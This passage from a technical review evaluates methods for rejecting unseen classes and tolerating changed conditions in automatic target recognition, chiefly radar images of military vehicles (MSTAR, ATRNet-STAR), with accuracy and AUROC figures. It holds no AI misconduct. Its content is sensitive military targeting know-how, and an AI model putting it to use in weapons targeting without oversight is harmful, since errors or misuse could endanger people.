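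With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, SEM's lead on near novelty was smaller: it scored 75.7%, and the Mahalanobis score reached 72.5%. On chest X-rays from other hospitals, SEM reached 97.2% against 80.0% for the Mahalanobis score, but the "near" new classes were bone X-rays and CT scans, which resemble chest X-rays much less than a T-62 resembles a T-72.

Independence is also doubtful in radar, because the first-layer averages cover the whole image, including the vehicle. An unlisted vehicle with unusually bright echoes would change the averages that are meant to represent style, and SEM would then subtract part of the evidence that the vehicle is new.

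### Following a change through a stream

DART, the method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, relies on known and unseen objects arriving together and undergoing the same change, rather than on a definition of style.

Suppose a T-72 in clear weather has a value of 0 on some feature, and an unlisted truck has a value of 4. If fog lowers every value by 10, the tank moves to −10 and the truck to −6. The two vehicles are still 4 apart, but the truck is now closer than the tank to the clear-weather average for T-72s, so a detector that measures distance from that average ranks the truck as more familiar.

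DART keeps two reference points, or prototypes, for each of several network layers: one for known objects and one for unseen objects. It updates them as follows:

1. It splits the first batch into two groups by softmax score, using the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones. The average features of each group become the first prototypes.
2. It scores each image in the next batch by its relative distance to the prototypes, 1 − d_known / (d_known + d_unseen), and averages this over the layers. In the fog example, an image at −9 is 1 from the known prototype and 3 from the unseen one, so it scores 0.75.
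3. It splits the batch again within each layer, drops images far from their own prototype, and averages the rest. Each new prototype is 80% the old one and 20% the new average.
4. Every tenth batch, it checks whether the prototypes have swapped roles by comparing them with the average of the images that have high softmax scores.

The layers matter because different changes damage different ones. Noise mostly harmed the later layers, while defocus blur harmed the earlier ones.

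The main test applied 15 kinds of corruption at full strength to photographs of both known and new classes, in batches of 100 each. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the average AUROC of the eleven rival methods that use stored training data fell from 84% on clean images to around 50%. The best of the eleven stayed at 74%, but AUROC fell to 26% for the single-layer Mahalanobis score and 38% for k-nearest neighbours, meaning that these two usually ranked new classes as more familiar than known ones.

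DART reached 89.1%, 9.04 points above the next best method, ODIN, which uses no stored training data. It also cut the FPR@95 from 59% to 19%. But nearly all of the gain came from images of scenes, textures, plants and animals. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, DART reached 66.6% and the next best method 65.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, another method that updates itself during use had a higher AUROC than DART, 83.6% against 77.7%.

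A bound in the paper suggests why near novelty is harder. If the prototypes are exact and the threshold lies halfway between them, the share of errors in each group is at most

4κ / ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖ is the distance between the prototypes and κ limits the variance of the features along the line joining them. With κ = 1, prototypes 10 apart guarantee an error of no more than 4%. At a distance of 2, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

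### Rare objects, single images and unequal conditions

Half of the images in DART's main test showed new classes, far more than most surveillance streams would contain. In a separate test, the AUROC fell from 94% to 70% when the share of images showing new classes was reduced from 20% to 10%. At 10%, the FPR@95 was 69%.

The paper's fix is to begin with five balanced batches and update more slowly. With these changes, the AUROC stayed at 96% when 10% of later images were new, and at 89% when only 1% were. The starting batches need no labels, but someone has to ensure that about half of their images show unseen objects. An ATR team might manage this by driving listed and unlisted vehicles past the sensor beforehand, though the unlisted ones would have to resemble those that appear later. Mixing all five sources of new images in one stream lowered the AUROC to 68%, even though mixtures of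 two worked well.

In a stream with no unseen objects, DART would still divide each batch into two groups. The "unseen" prototype would represent known vehicles that the classifier had classified with low confidence.

DART can't start from a single image, because one image can't form two groups. It can process images one at a time after a balanced start-up set. For photographs of places, the AUROC was 52% with 10 start-up images and 76% with 200, compared with 96% when DART processed images in full batches. For plants and animals, it was 92% with only 10 start-up images.

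DART depends on the assumption that known and new classes undergo the same change. When the known photographs had the strongest corruption and the new ones had a weaker version, its AUROC fell below 0.4%, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of known and new photographs in the wrong order. The check for swapped prototypes probably failed because the softmax score had also reversed. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* describes such a difference in corruption as unlikely when everything appears in the same scene. That is reasonable for fog or a change of sensor, but less so for ATR conditions that affect individual vehicles. One tank may be under netting or partly behind a tree while an unlisted truck stands in the open, and the two may face different ways.

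### Learning from unlabelled deployment images

In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) retrain the recogniser instead. Their method, CoLOR, needs the labelled training images and unlabelled images from deployment.

A "domain discriminator" trained to tell deployment images from training images should learn to recognise new classes, because they appear only in the deployment images. If deployment also brings more snow, it may learn to recognise snow. CoLOR adds a constraint, flagging as many deployment images as possible while flagging no more than a small share β of the training images (1% in the experiments).

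Suppose a library of 10,000 images includes 500 in snow. The 1,000 deployment images show 900 known vehicles in snow, 50 known vehicles on grass and 50 unlisted vehicles on grass. A rule that flags snow would flag 90% of the deployment images, but it would violate the constraint because it would also flag 5% of the library. A rule that flags the unlisted vehicles would flag 5% of the deployment images and none of the library. If only 50 library images showed snow, however, the snow rule would flag 0.5% of the library and satisfy the constraint. CoLOR could then choose it over the unlisted-vehicle rule because it flags more deployment images.

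CoLOR's network has one output layer for the known classes and several for novelty, each trained for a different possible share of new objects. It keeps the novelty layer that flags the most held-out deployment images while staying within the 1% limit.

The guarantee holds under two conditions. Some rule available to the model must separate the new class perfectly from the known ones, and the known objects seen in deployment must fall within the range that the training data cover. Their proportions may change, so the guarantee can extend to a snowy month if the training library includes a little snow, but not if it includes none. Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition, which is enough when only the proportions of the known classes change, can leave every algorithm no better than chance under more general changes.

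They prove a sharper result for a simplified linear model with more parameters than training images. When new objects are rare and the change in conditions is much stronger than the signal of the new class, the discriminator's AUROC is very likely below 50%, while the constrained rule's is above 90%.

The experiments support this most clearly on photographs of scenes, where the known classes were indoor and the new ones outdoor. About 7% of the deployment images were from new classes. The shift, a change in the mix of subtypes within each known class, lowered the discriminator's AUROC from 100% to 91%, and CoLOR's only to 98%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly measures the share of flagged images that are really new, was 0.91 for CoLOR and 0.54 for the discriminator.

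Indoor and outdoor scenes are easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, where the network had no pretraining, CoLOR's AUROC was 77%, compared with 76% for a method that used no deployment images. Perfect separation is a strong assumption for confusers because some T-62s and T-72s may look identical at a given radar resolution and angle.

Tolerating changed conditions is useful only if the classifier can still label the accepted objects correctly. CoLOR's retraining also affects these labels. After the shift, CoLOR labelled 83% of the known scenes correctly, compared with 72% for an ordinary classifier. DART leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can't correct the labels of the objects it accepts. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* found a similar limit in methods that modify features before scoring. On average, these methods left accuracy on corrupted photographs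 unchanged.

### Naming the kind of change

A system could also report the kind of change and leave the decision to a later rule or an analyst. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a single score can't identify the kind of change in general. For example, a T-72 in snow and a truck on grass may both have a distance of 9 from the training data, which doesn't show what kind of change produced each distance.

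Their proof starts with images that share the same score. Shifting probability among these images changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores. At least two different shifts are therefore indistinguishable from the training data in any test that uses only that score. The proof doesn't show that snow and new vehicles are two such shifts. The same argument applies to a list of scores whenever different images can share the same list, so adding scores can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

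The method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from training images. It adds noise to the image x at several strengths σ, lets the model D_σ clean up each noisy version x_σ, and measures the difference in several ways:

φ_σ⁽ᵐ⁾(x) = d⁽ᵐ⁾(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ))

Each measure m captures something different, such as pixel error, local structure, perceived similarity, texture or fine detail. The full list of numbers describes how the reconstruction changes with the noise level. A standard outlier detector can use the list to flag unfamiliar images, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples can identify the kind of change.

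The test used ImageNet as the familiar data and five kinds of unfamiliar image: difficult photographs of known classes, new objects, corrupted photographs, small CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits. DISC flagged the unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 74%, compared with 65% for the best standard detector. A classifier using DISC's numbers identified the kind of image correctly 62% of the time, compared with 34% when it used the scores of all the standard detectors together. Without labelled examples, grouping the images by DISC's numbers gave 48% accuracy.

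DISC's advantage was much smaller when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. It classified 71.3% of the changes correctly, compared with 70.8% for the combined standard detectors. Combining standard detectors may therefore be enough in simpler settings, and it doesn't require running a diffusion model at many noise levels.

The 62% is also an average over five very different kinds of image, so it doesn't show how often DISC confuses difficult photographs of known classes with new objects, the most important mistake for rejection. None of the five kinds is a new object under changed conditions, such as a T-62 in snow, for which the correct answer would include both changes. In radar, rules based on the known collection geometry may provide part of the answer without the image.

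### Requirements and tests on target images

| Method | Data needed at deployment | Single image or batch | Change tolerated | Tested on radar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEM | Only the image | Single image | Changes of style that are independent of class | No; digits, photographs and X-rays |
| DART | A stream of known and unseen objects | Batches, or single images after a balanced start-up set | Changes that affect known and unseen objects alike | No; photographs |
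| CoLOR | Unlabelled deployment images, plus the labelled training set | A collection for retraining, then single images | New proportions of conditions that the library already covers | No; photographs and product reviews |
| DISC | Only the image, but naming a change requires earlier labelled examples | Single image | None by itself; it names the change so that another rule can decide | No; photographs and tables of data |

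No published work seems to test any of these four methods on radar or infrared images of military targets. Radar researchers have often treated rejecting new classes and tolerating changed conditions as separate problems. Zhou and colleagues describe methods that train a network to produce similar features across sensors, angles and resolutions, and warn that changes in these conditions also make different classes look more alike. If the images used for this training include vehicles outside the library, matching the features could make those vehicles harder to distinguish from library classes.

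In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) set out to handle new classes rather than changed conditions. They added a module for detecting unknown classes to an ATR system and outperformed many open-set methods on DSIAC, a collection of target images. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) addresses both problems. Its method trains on radar images taken at a depression angle of 17° and is tested on recognition and rejection at other angles and with different versions of the targets.

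## Radar experiments on changed angle, terrain and incomplete reference libraries

Radar image classifiers often mislabel vehicles from their reference library when conditions change. Networks with accuracy above 90% in familiar conditions can fall below 25% on new terrain or at a much steeper viewing angle. They may have relied partly on the ground around the vehicle for their original accuracy.

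### Why a vehicle's radar image changes

Each pixel in a radar image adds up the waves that return from one small patch. Two reflecting points in that patch can reinforce or cancel each other, depending on their distances from the radar. This interference also produces speckle, the grainy pattern in radar images. At 9.6 GHz, one of the two frequencies that Liu and colleagues used for ATRNet-STAR, the wavelength is 3.1 centimetres. The wave travels out and back, so if the difference between the two distances changes by 0.8 centimetres, reinforcement becomes cancellation. Turning the vehicle by about five degrees can cause that change for two points 10 centimetres apart.

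The depression angle also changes the overall shape. A radar places echoes by distance, and the top of a vehicle is closer to an airborne radar than the base directly below it. The top therefore appears shifted towards the radar, an effect known as layover. The vehicle also blocks the beam and leaves a dark shadow behind it. On flat ground, a point at height h gives

layover shift = h tan θ

shadow length = h / tan θ

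where θ is the depression angle. For a vehicle two metres high, the numbers are:

| Depression angle | Layover shift | Shadow length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 0.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 30° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |

Terrain can change a vehicle's own echoes as well as the background. Liu and colleagues compare images of one SUV in three scenes. On bare soil nothing interferes with it, but in the factory scene the shadows of other objects can hide part of it, and in woodland the layover of nearby trees can mix their echoes with its own. Moving a turret or adding equipment also alters a vehicle's echoes, because it changes which surfaces reflect the beam.

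### The MSTAR experiments of the 1990s

Engineers of the time could compare a new image with stored measurements or with predictions from a computer model of each vehicle. Keydel and colleagues argued that stored measurements limit a system to the conditions in its reference database. A model-based system can predict how a given vehicle would look at a given angle with its turret turned, without retraining for each new case. The MSTAR programme used the model-based approach and chose its extended operating conditions to test it.

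Some features were fairly stable. In *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, Bhanu and Jones (1999) found strong reflecting points in real MSTAR images that stayed within about one pixel in position and about 10% in strength when the turret of a T-72 or a ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun turned. The same held for different configurations of a vehicle and for a small change in depression angle. They built a recogniser on these points.

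Most later work trained neural networks on the measured images, which brings back the limitation that Keydel and colleagues described. The standard MSTAR test hardly exposes this limitation because networks train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°, with the vehicles standing in similar grass.

### Recognising vehicles by the grass around them

In MSTAR, the grass around the vehicles helps to identify them because the training and test backgrounds are correlated. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, lists this correlation among the dataset's major deficiencies and warns that SAMPLE may share it.

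In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much eight networks relied on the background. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and surrounding clutter, replaced regions with faint noise, and recorded the score of the correct class. A region's Shapley value is the average change in that score when the region is restored, over every order in which the three could be restored. Across the networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the three regions' total Shapley value. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had the highest test accuracy of the eight at 98.2%, clutter contributed 50% and the vehicle only 27%.

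One cause is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean vehicle pixel / mean clutter pixel)

A vehicle four times as bright as the grass has a vehicle-to-clutter ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR this ratio differs between vehicle types but is similar in training and test images of the same type. The height, density and moisture of the grass can affect it. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that every image had a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, the networks relied on the clutter less. The larger networks still used it, apparently because rescaling does not change its texture.

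### Removing the vehicle from the image

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether newer data and models avoid this shortcut. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs. Shaya trained and tested it on whole images, images with a square around the vehicle set to zero, and images with everything outside such a square set to zero. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

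| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, standard conditions | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Shaya got the 73.3% on MSTAR after blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-pixel image, which left a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. Blanking out a smaller square of 64 pixels gave almost the same result, 74.9%. The useful information is therefore spread through the clutter and doesn't come only from the edge of the vehicle.

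In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off-centre, so the position of the blank square might have revealed the class. A network that received only the outline of the square scored 5.2%, compared with 63.3% when the background was visible. The random split may explain some of the remaining accuracy, because it can put images of the same patch of ground in both the training and the test set. These repeated images exist because the radar recorded in four polarisations (different orientations of the transmitted and received wave).

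These figures show that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles. They don't show how much a network trained on whole images uses the background, because Shaya retrained the network for each kind of input. The Shapley values are more direct evidence of that, as is an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites. In that experiment, removing the clutter from the test images cut the accuracy of an already trained MSTAR classifier from 98% to 33%, and removing the vehicle instead cut it to 27%. Part of each drop could be because images with a piece missing look different from those the classifier was trained on.

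### New terrain

The last row of Shaya's table comes from the dataset's official scene test. The network trained on vehicles in the sandstone and bare soil scenes, then classified vehicles in the city, factory and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy to 30.8%, with gains in all three new scenes. The background had previously helped classification but now reduced accuracy, as Liu and colleagues had suspected when they published the dataset.

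But the shortcut explains only a small part of the fall. The network that received only a square around the vehicle still lost 64 points between the old scenes and the new ones, compared with 74 for the network that received the whole image. The square measured 80 by 80 pixels, while the median bounding box was 45 by 45, so about two thirds of the visible area was still ground. Shadows and tree echoes that fall on the vehicle itself probably cause some of the remaining loss.

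Viewing direction may add to the difficulty in the city, where Liu and colleagues recorded each vehicle at 5° steps around the compass, compared with 30° steps in the training scenes. It can't be the main cause, though, because they also recorded the factory images at 30° steps, and accuracy on those was only 23.9%.

Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers of their own on this and other changes. Their results put the loss from terrain in context:

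| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Simple scenes to complex scenes | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| Depression angle of 15° to steeper angles | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Views from one 60° sector to all other directions | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| X-band radar to Ku-band radar | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
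| One polarisation to the other three | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Changing the radar band or polarisation reduced performance much less than changing the scene or the angle. Changing the sensor caused larger losses in *OpenEarthSensing*, but those changes included switching from colour to infrared, whereas both bands here came from radars on the same drone.

HDANet, which learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings as an extra training task, had the best result on new scenes. It scored 27.6% in woodland, compared with 4.2% for ConvNeXt. Shaya's version of ConvNeXt scored 20.0% there, so performance depends heavily on how the model is trained. No method in either study recognised most vehicles correctly in new scenes.

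### Does pretraining on radar images help?

SARATR-X, the second model in the table, is a foundation model, a network pretrained on a large dataset for use in many tasks. It learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. If ConvNeXt had learned the wrong features from photographs, pretraining on radar images might have corrected them.

Shaya found that SARATR-X could extract more information from the background than ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR, about six and four points higher than ConvNeXt. The two models were nearly equal on whole images, so the usual accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with the whole image and 26.1% with only the vehicle. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of images teaches a model to represent terrain texture well,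 but didn't test this. The ranking of the two models on new scenes is uncertain, since Liu and colleagues found the opposite order.

Training aimed at changed conditions can also leave a network relying on background clutter. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a network trained on simulated SAMPLE images with a method meant to produce the same features for different kinds of data. The network handled the change to measured images but still based its decisions partly on the clutter.

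*XuanJian-DINOSAR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) continued training DINOv2 on more than 360,000 radar images, with an added penalty when a patch's features change under simulated speckle or altered brightness. The paper also describes earlier work by Inkawhich, in which an unadapted DINOv2 tended to separate SAMPLE images by whether they were simulated or measured. Further training on radar images made the vehicle classes easier to separate. This is a good reason to continue training on radar data, but simulated speckle doesn't reproduce a new viewing angle or the layover of a tree.

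### Gaps in depression angle

A library with more angles usually also has more images, so it is hard to tell whether the extra angles or the extra images improve accuracy. Shaya separated the two effects by training every network on 230 ATRNet-STAR images per class, divided equally among its training angles. The experiment covered all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles from 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, and tested each network at the angles left out of its training.

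Average accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from that angle.

When the total number of training images was fixed, adding training angles didn't improve accuracy. With the nearest training angle 15° from the test angle, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3% accuracy. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and training on both sides of the test angle, at 30° and 60°, gave 71.3%. Training at 15° and 30° gave only 63.9%, because half of the images came from an angle farther from the test angle. Extra angles might help if there were more training images in total.

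The size of the gap explains only part of the results, however. Moving from 30° to 45° gave 71.0%, but moving from 45° to 60° gave 41.6%, about the same as the 30° move from 15° to 45°. An engineer therefore can't apply one loss per degree across the whole range. Shaya suggests, without testing this, that shadows, layover and the main reflecting points change fastest at steep angles. The geometry above supports this for layover but not for shadows, which change fastest at shallow angles. The experiment also doesn't show what happens at gaps smaller than 15°, where the work of Bhanu and Jones gives some reason for optimism.

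Liu and colleagues' baselines suggest how much extra data would help. They trained their ConvNeXt only on images taken at 15°, with more than twice as many per class as Shaya used.

| Test angle, after training at 15° | Shaya, 230 images per class | Liu and colleagues, more than twice as many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| 45° | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 60° | 22.4% | 21.3% |

The advantage shrinks as the difference in angle grows and is gone at 60°. The comparison is rough because the training methods also differed, but it suggests that adding images from the wrong angle helps little when the difference is large.

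Liu and colleagues found similar losses when the viewing angle around the vehicle changed. After training on views from 0° to 60°, ConvNeXt scored 26.2% on the next 60° and 10.6% between 240° and 300°. Its score rose to 36.6% between 300° and 360°. That sector borders the training views and, for a vehicle with similar left and right sides, is roughly their mirror image.

### When only some vehicles have images at an angle

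In these experiments, every class lacked images at the test angle. Real libraries are more likely to cover an angle for some vehicles and not for others. MSTAR itself has such gaps near 30° and 45°. Shaya built a controlled version from the 40 classes of ATRNet-STAR:

1. Choose a first angle, A, and a second angle, B, at which the network will be tested.
2. Give ten classes 230 training images each, all taken at A. These are the missing classes.
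3. Give each of the other 30 classes 115 images at A and 115 at B, so that every class has the same total.
4. Test all 40 classes at B.
5. Repeat with a different ten missing classes until every class has been missing once.

The earlier networks that trained only at A are the baseline. The missing classes have the same number of images in both experiments, and only the other classes gain images at B.

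| Training angle A and test angle B | Accuracy when no class has images at B | Accuracy on missing classes when the others have them | Accuracy on the other classes | Missing-class images labelled as one of the other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

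Improving the library for 30 vehicles worsened recognition of the other ten. At the largest gap, accuracy on the missing classes ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%, depending mostly on which classes were missing.

When the classifier mislabelled images from the missing classes, it assigned them to the other 30 classes more often than chance would predict. The shares, calculated from Shaya's table, are 84%, 96% and 98%, whereas random choice among the wrong classes would give 77%. Even at a gap of 30°, nearly all of these wrong labels were vehicles that had training images at the test angle. The 68.7% in the second row is below the 75% expected from random choice among all 40 classes because it is a share of all missing-class images, including those labelled correctly.

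This is probably because the angle itself has become evidence about the class. A class probability depends partly on how common the class is, and a network that recognises the depression angle c can use P(k | c), how common class k is at that angle.

In the training set, the ten missing classes supply 40% of the images at A and none at B. P(k | B) is therefore zero for each of them, and a network that can recognise angle B lowers its training error by never choosing them there. Real networks follow this rule only approximately. Suppose a network behaves as if each missing class had a probability of 0.1% at B and each of the others 3.3%. If an image from a missing class fit that class 20 times better than the closest rival among the others, the network would still choose the rival, because 20 × 0.1% is only 2%. At a gap of 15° the effect is small, perhaps because images at 30° and 45° look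 too similar for the network to rely on the difference.

Other conditions could have the same effect. If a library had snow images only of BMP-2s, a network could learn to associate snow with the BMP-2 and mislabel a T-72 in snow as one. Shaya varied only the depression angle, using three pairs of angles and one type of network, and the vehicles were civilian cars, buses and trucks. The size of the effect for tanks is unknown, although the explanation does not depend on the type of vehicle.

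These errors may be hard for a detector to catch because only the combination of vehicle and angle is new. The library contains the vehicle at other angles and other vehicles at the same angle. The image could therefore be close to the training images of the wrong class under a detector's distance measure. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but the experiment counted only the labels assigned, so a threshold on the softmax score might still have rejected some of the misidentified images.

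## Radar experiments that test rejection on both kinds of change

Very few radar studies have tested the same detector on both unseen vehicles and known vehicles under changed conditions. The two most direct tests come from US military laboratories. In both tests, a threshold that rejected unseen objects well also rejected most known vehicles at a steep viewing angle. Other radar and infrared experiments show that rejection also depends heavily on which vehicles the library contains.

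### Seven known vehicles and three unseen ones

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, aimed to build a classifier that needs only a few labelled images of each vehicle. A network first learned general radar features from about 100,000 unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same image. About 90% of these images showed ships, and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. A small classifier then learned to recognise the MSTAR vehicles from these fixed features, using 1 to 25 labelled images per class. In one version, the unlabelled images also served as the sample outliers for outlier exposure.

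The detector uses the maximum softmax probability, but divides every logit by 100 first. With K known classes, the score is then approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (f_max − f̄) / 100)

where f_max is the highest logit and f̄ is the average. The score depends on how far the best class stands above the average, whereas the ordinary softmax score depends mostly on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose an image gets logits of 8, 7 and 0 for a T-72, a BMP-2 and a truck, and another gets 5, 2 and 2. The ordinary top probabilities are 73% and 91%, so the second image looks more familiar. After the division, the first one does. An image that could show either of two known vehicles can therefore still count as familiar.

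Inkawhich repeated each test 250 times. For each run of the rejection tests, Inkawhich drew seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types at random as the library and held out the other three. The remaining test sets were random noise, handwritten digits and simulated radar images of other vehicles. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each test set from ordinary images of the known vehicles.

| Unseen input | 1 image per class, with outlier exposure | 25 images per class, without | 25 images per class, with |
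| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 56.0% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 93.2% | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 87.9% | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Random noise | 98.5% | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 94.1% | 22.2% | 95.8% |

Without outlier exposure, the detector ranked noise as more familiar than a real library vehicle nearly four times out of five. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later research. Outlier exposure corrected the ranking almost completely, although noise and digits look nothing like ships. For the held-out vehicles, which are the realistic confusers, it raised the AUROC by only 2.3 points, while more labelled images raised it from 56% to 84%.

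Outlier exposure reduced accuracy only slightly in this design. With four known types and 25 images of each, the classifier correctly labelled 81% of images at a depression angle of 30° with outlier exposure and 82% without it. Li and colleagues found a much larger loss on photographs under changed conditions. The results may differ because Inkawhich kept the features fixed, so the outliers could affect only the small classifier on top of them.

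### One threshold for two kinds of image

Inkawhich then plotted the scores of three groups: known vehicles at 15°, close to the training angle of 17°; known vehicles at 30°; and held-out vehicles under ordinary conditions. The known vehicles at 15° were fairly well separated from the held-out vehicles, but those at 30° received low scores, as the held-out vehicles did. Therefore, no threshold rejects most held-out vehicles while accepting most known vehicles at 30°.

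The plot gives no number for the overlap, but a rough calculation shows how much harm it could do. The calculation assumes that the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, that the AUROC for the held-out vehicles is 84%, and, as the extreme case, that known vehicles at 30° score exactly like held-out ones.

| Threshold set to accept | Known vehicles near the training angle accepted | Known vehicles at 30° accepted | Held-out vehicles accepted |
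| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of known vehicles near the training angle | 80% | 29% | 29% |
| 80% of known vehicles at 30° | 99% | 80% | 80% |

Under the first threshold, the system rejects 71 of every 100 known vehicles at 30°. If the classifier labels 81 of the 100 correctly, at least 52 of those rejections discard a correct label, even if all 29 accepted labels are correct. Under the second threshold, the detector rejects almost nothing.

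However, the plot doesn't include held-out vehicles at 30°. A radar looking down at 30° sees every vehicle in the scene at about that angle, so it would be more useful to compare known and unseen vehicles at 30°. The experiment shows that one threshold can't serve both angles, but if the unseen vehicles scored even lower than the known ones at 30°, a separate threshold for each angle could solve much of the problem. A radar system normally records its own depression angle, so it could select the matching threshold. Setting each threshold would require some images of known vehicles at that angle.

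### A method that seems to escape the conflict

*An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* reports much better results on the same kind of test. Each training round draws a new split of the six library classes, treating four as known and two as unknown. This trains the network to reject real vehicles, which resemble likely confusers more than ships do. The table shows the results for the largest of five training set sizes.

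| Test condition | Known vehicles accepted | Unseen vehicles accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 15° | 97.9% | 0.4% |
| Different versions of the vehicles | 94.6% | 0.9% |
| Changed depression angle | 97.0% | 8.0% |

At the changed angle, the meta-learning method accepted about as many known vehicles as before, but about twenty times as many unseen ones. This failure is different from the one Inkawhich found, and much milder. If this result held up, an engineer could accept known vehicles at a new angle and still reject more than 90% of unseen ones.

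Only four of the ten MSTAR vehicle types have images near 30°, so a test with six known and four unseen classes isn't possible at that angle, and the paper doesn't explain which classes it used instead. At the five training set sizes, the published shares of unseen vehicles accepted at the changed angle equal 33, 31, 30, 25 and 23 out of 288. MSTAR has about 288 images of each available type at 30°, so the "unseen vehicles" were probably a single type. The result may not hold for other types, because a detector that rejects one unseen type well can still fail on another.

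*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) shows how large that difference can be. Lee and Kim trained a small network on five MSTAR types and used the other five as unseen classes, then swapped the two groups. Both versions used a quarter of the available training data, and the test images came from nearly the same depression angle as the training images.

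| Library | Unseen | AUROC of the Mahalanobis score | Unseen vehicles rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23/4 | 91% | 80% |
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23/4 | 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 45% | 9% |

The last column uses a threshold that Lee and Kim set from the training images alone, as a real user would have to. With that threshold, the detector accepted about 85% of known vehicles in both cases, so a user who checked only known vehicles could not have noticed that rejection had nearly stopped working. The other detectors they tested also got worse after the swap, but by less. OpenMax, which adjusts the class probabilities by an image's distance from each class average, fell from 74% to 62%.

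Their own method replaces each feature vector with its differences from the training images of each class. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on the harder split from 45% to 63% but lowered it on the easier one from 91% to 87%. The choice of library therefore mattered more than the choice between these methods, so Inkawhich's 84%, an average over random splits, may include some splits on which the detector was close to useless.

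### Known vehicles that the detector flags

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, asked whether a user can learn from a detector's flags when to stop trusting a classifier. The team, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a defence contractor, trained 50 copies of one network on simulated SAMPLE images, varying only the random starting weights.

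The training images contained unusually heavy random noise. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to make many vehicles hard to see. Adding the noise raised the networks' accuracy on real radar images measured at 17° from 11–26% to 73–92%. The team also used these images to choose the noise level, so the test was not completely independent.

The detector used a nearest-neighbour score on the network's features, with a threshold set to flag 1% of images like those in training. Rainey and colleagues examined four of the 50 networks in detail. Model A was the weakest of the four on the measured images at 17°, and model D the strongest.

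| Test images | Model A: flagged | Model A: accuracy | Model D: flagged | Model D: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise | 1.6% | 95.7% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66.2% | 98.4% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Measured, 13.5° to 17.5° | 30.2% | 69.0% | 32.1% | 87.2% |
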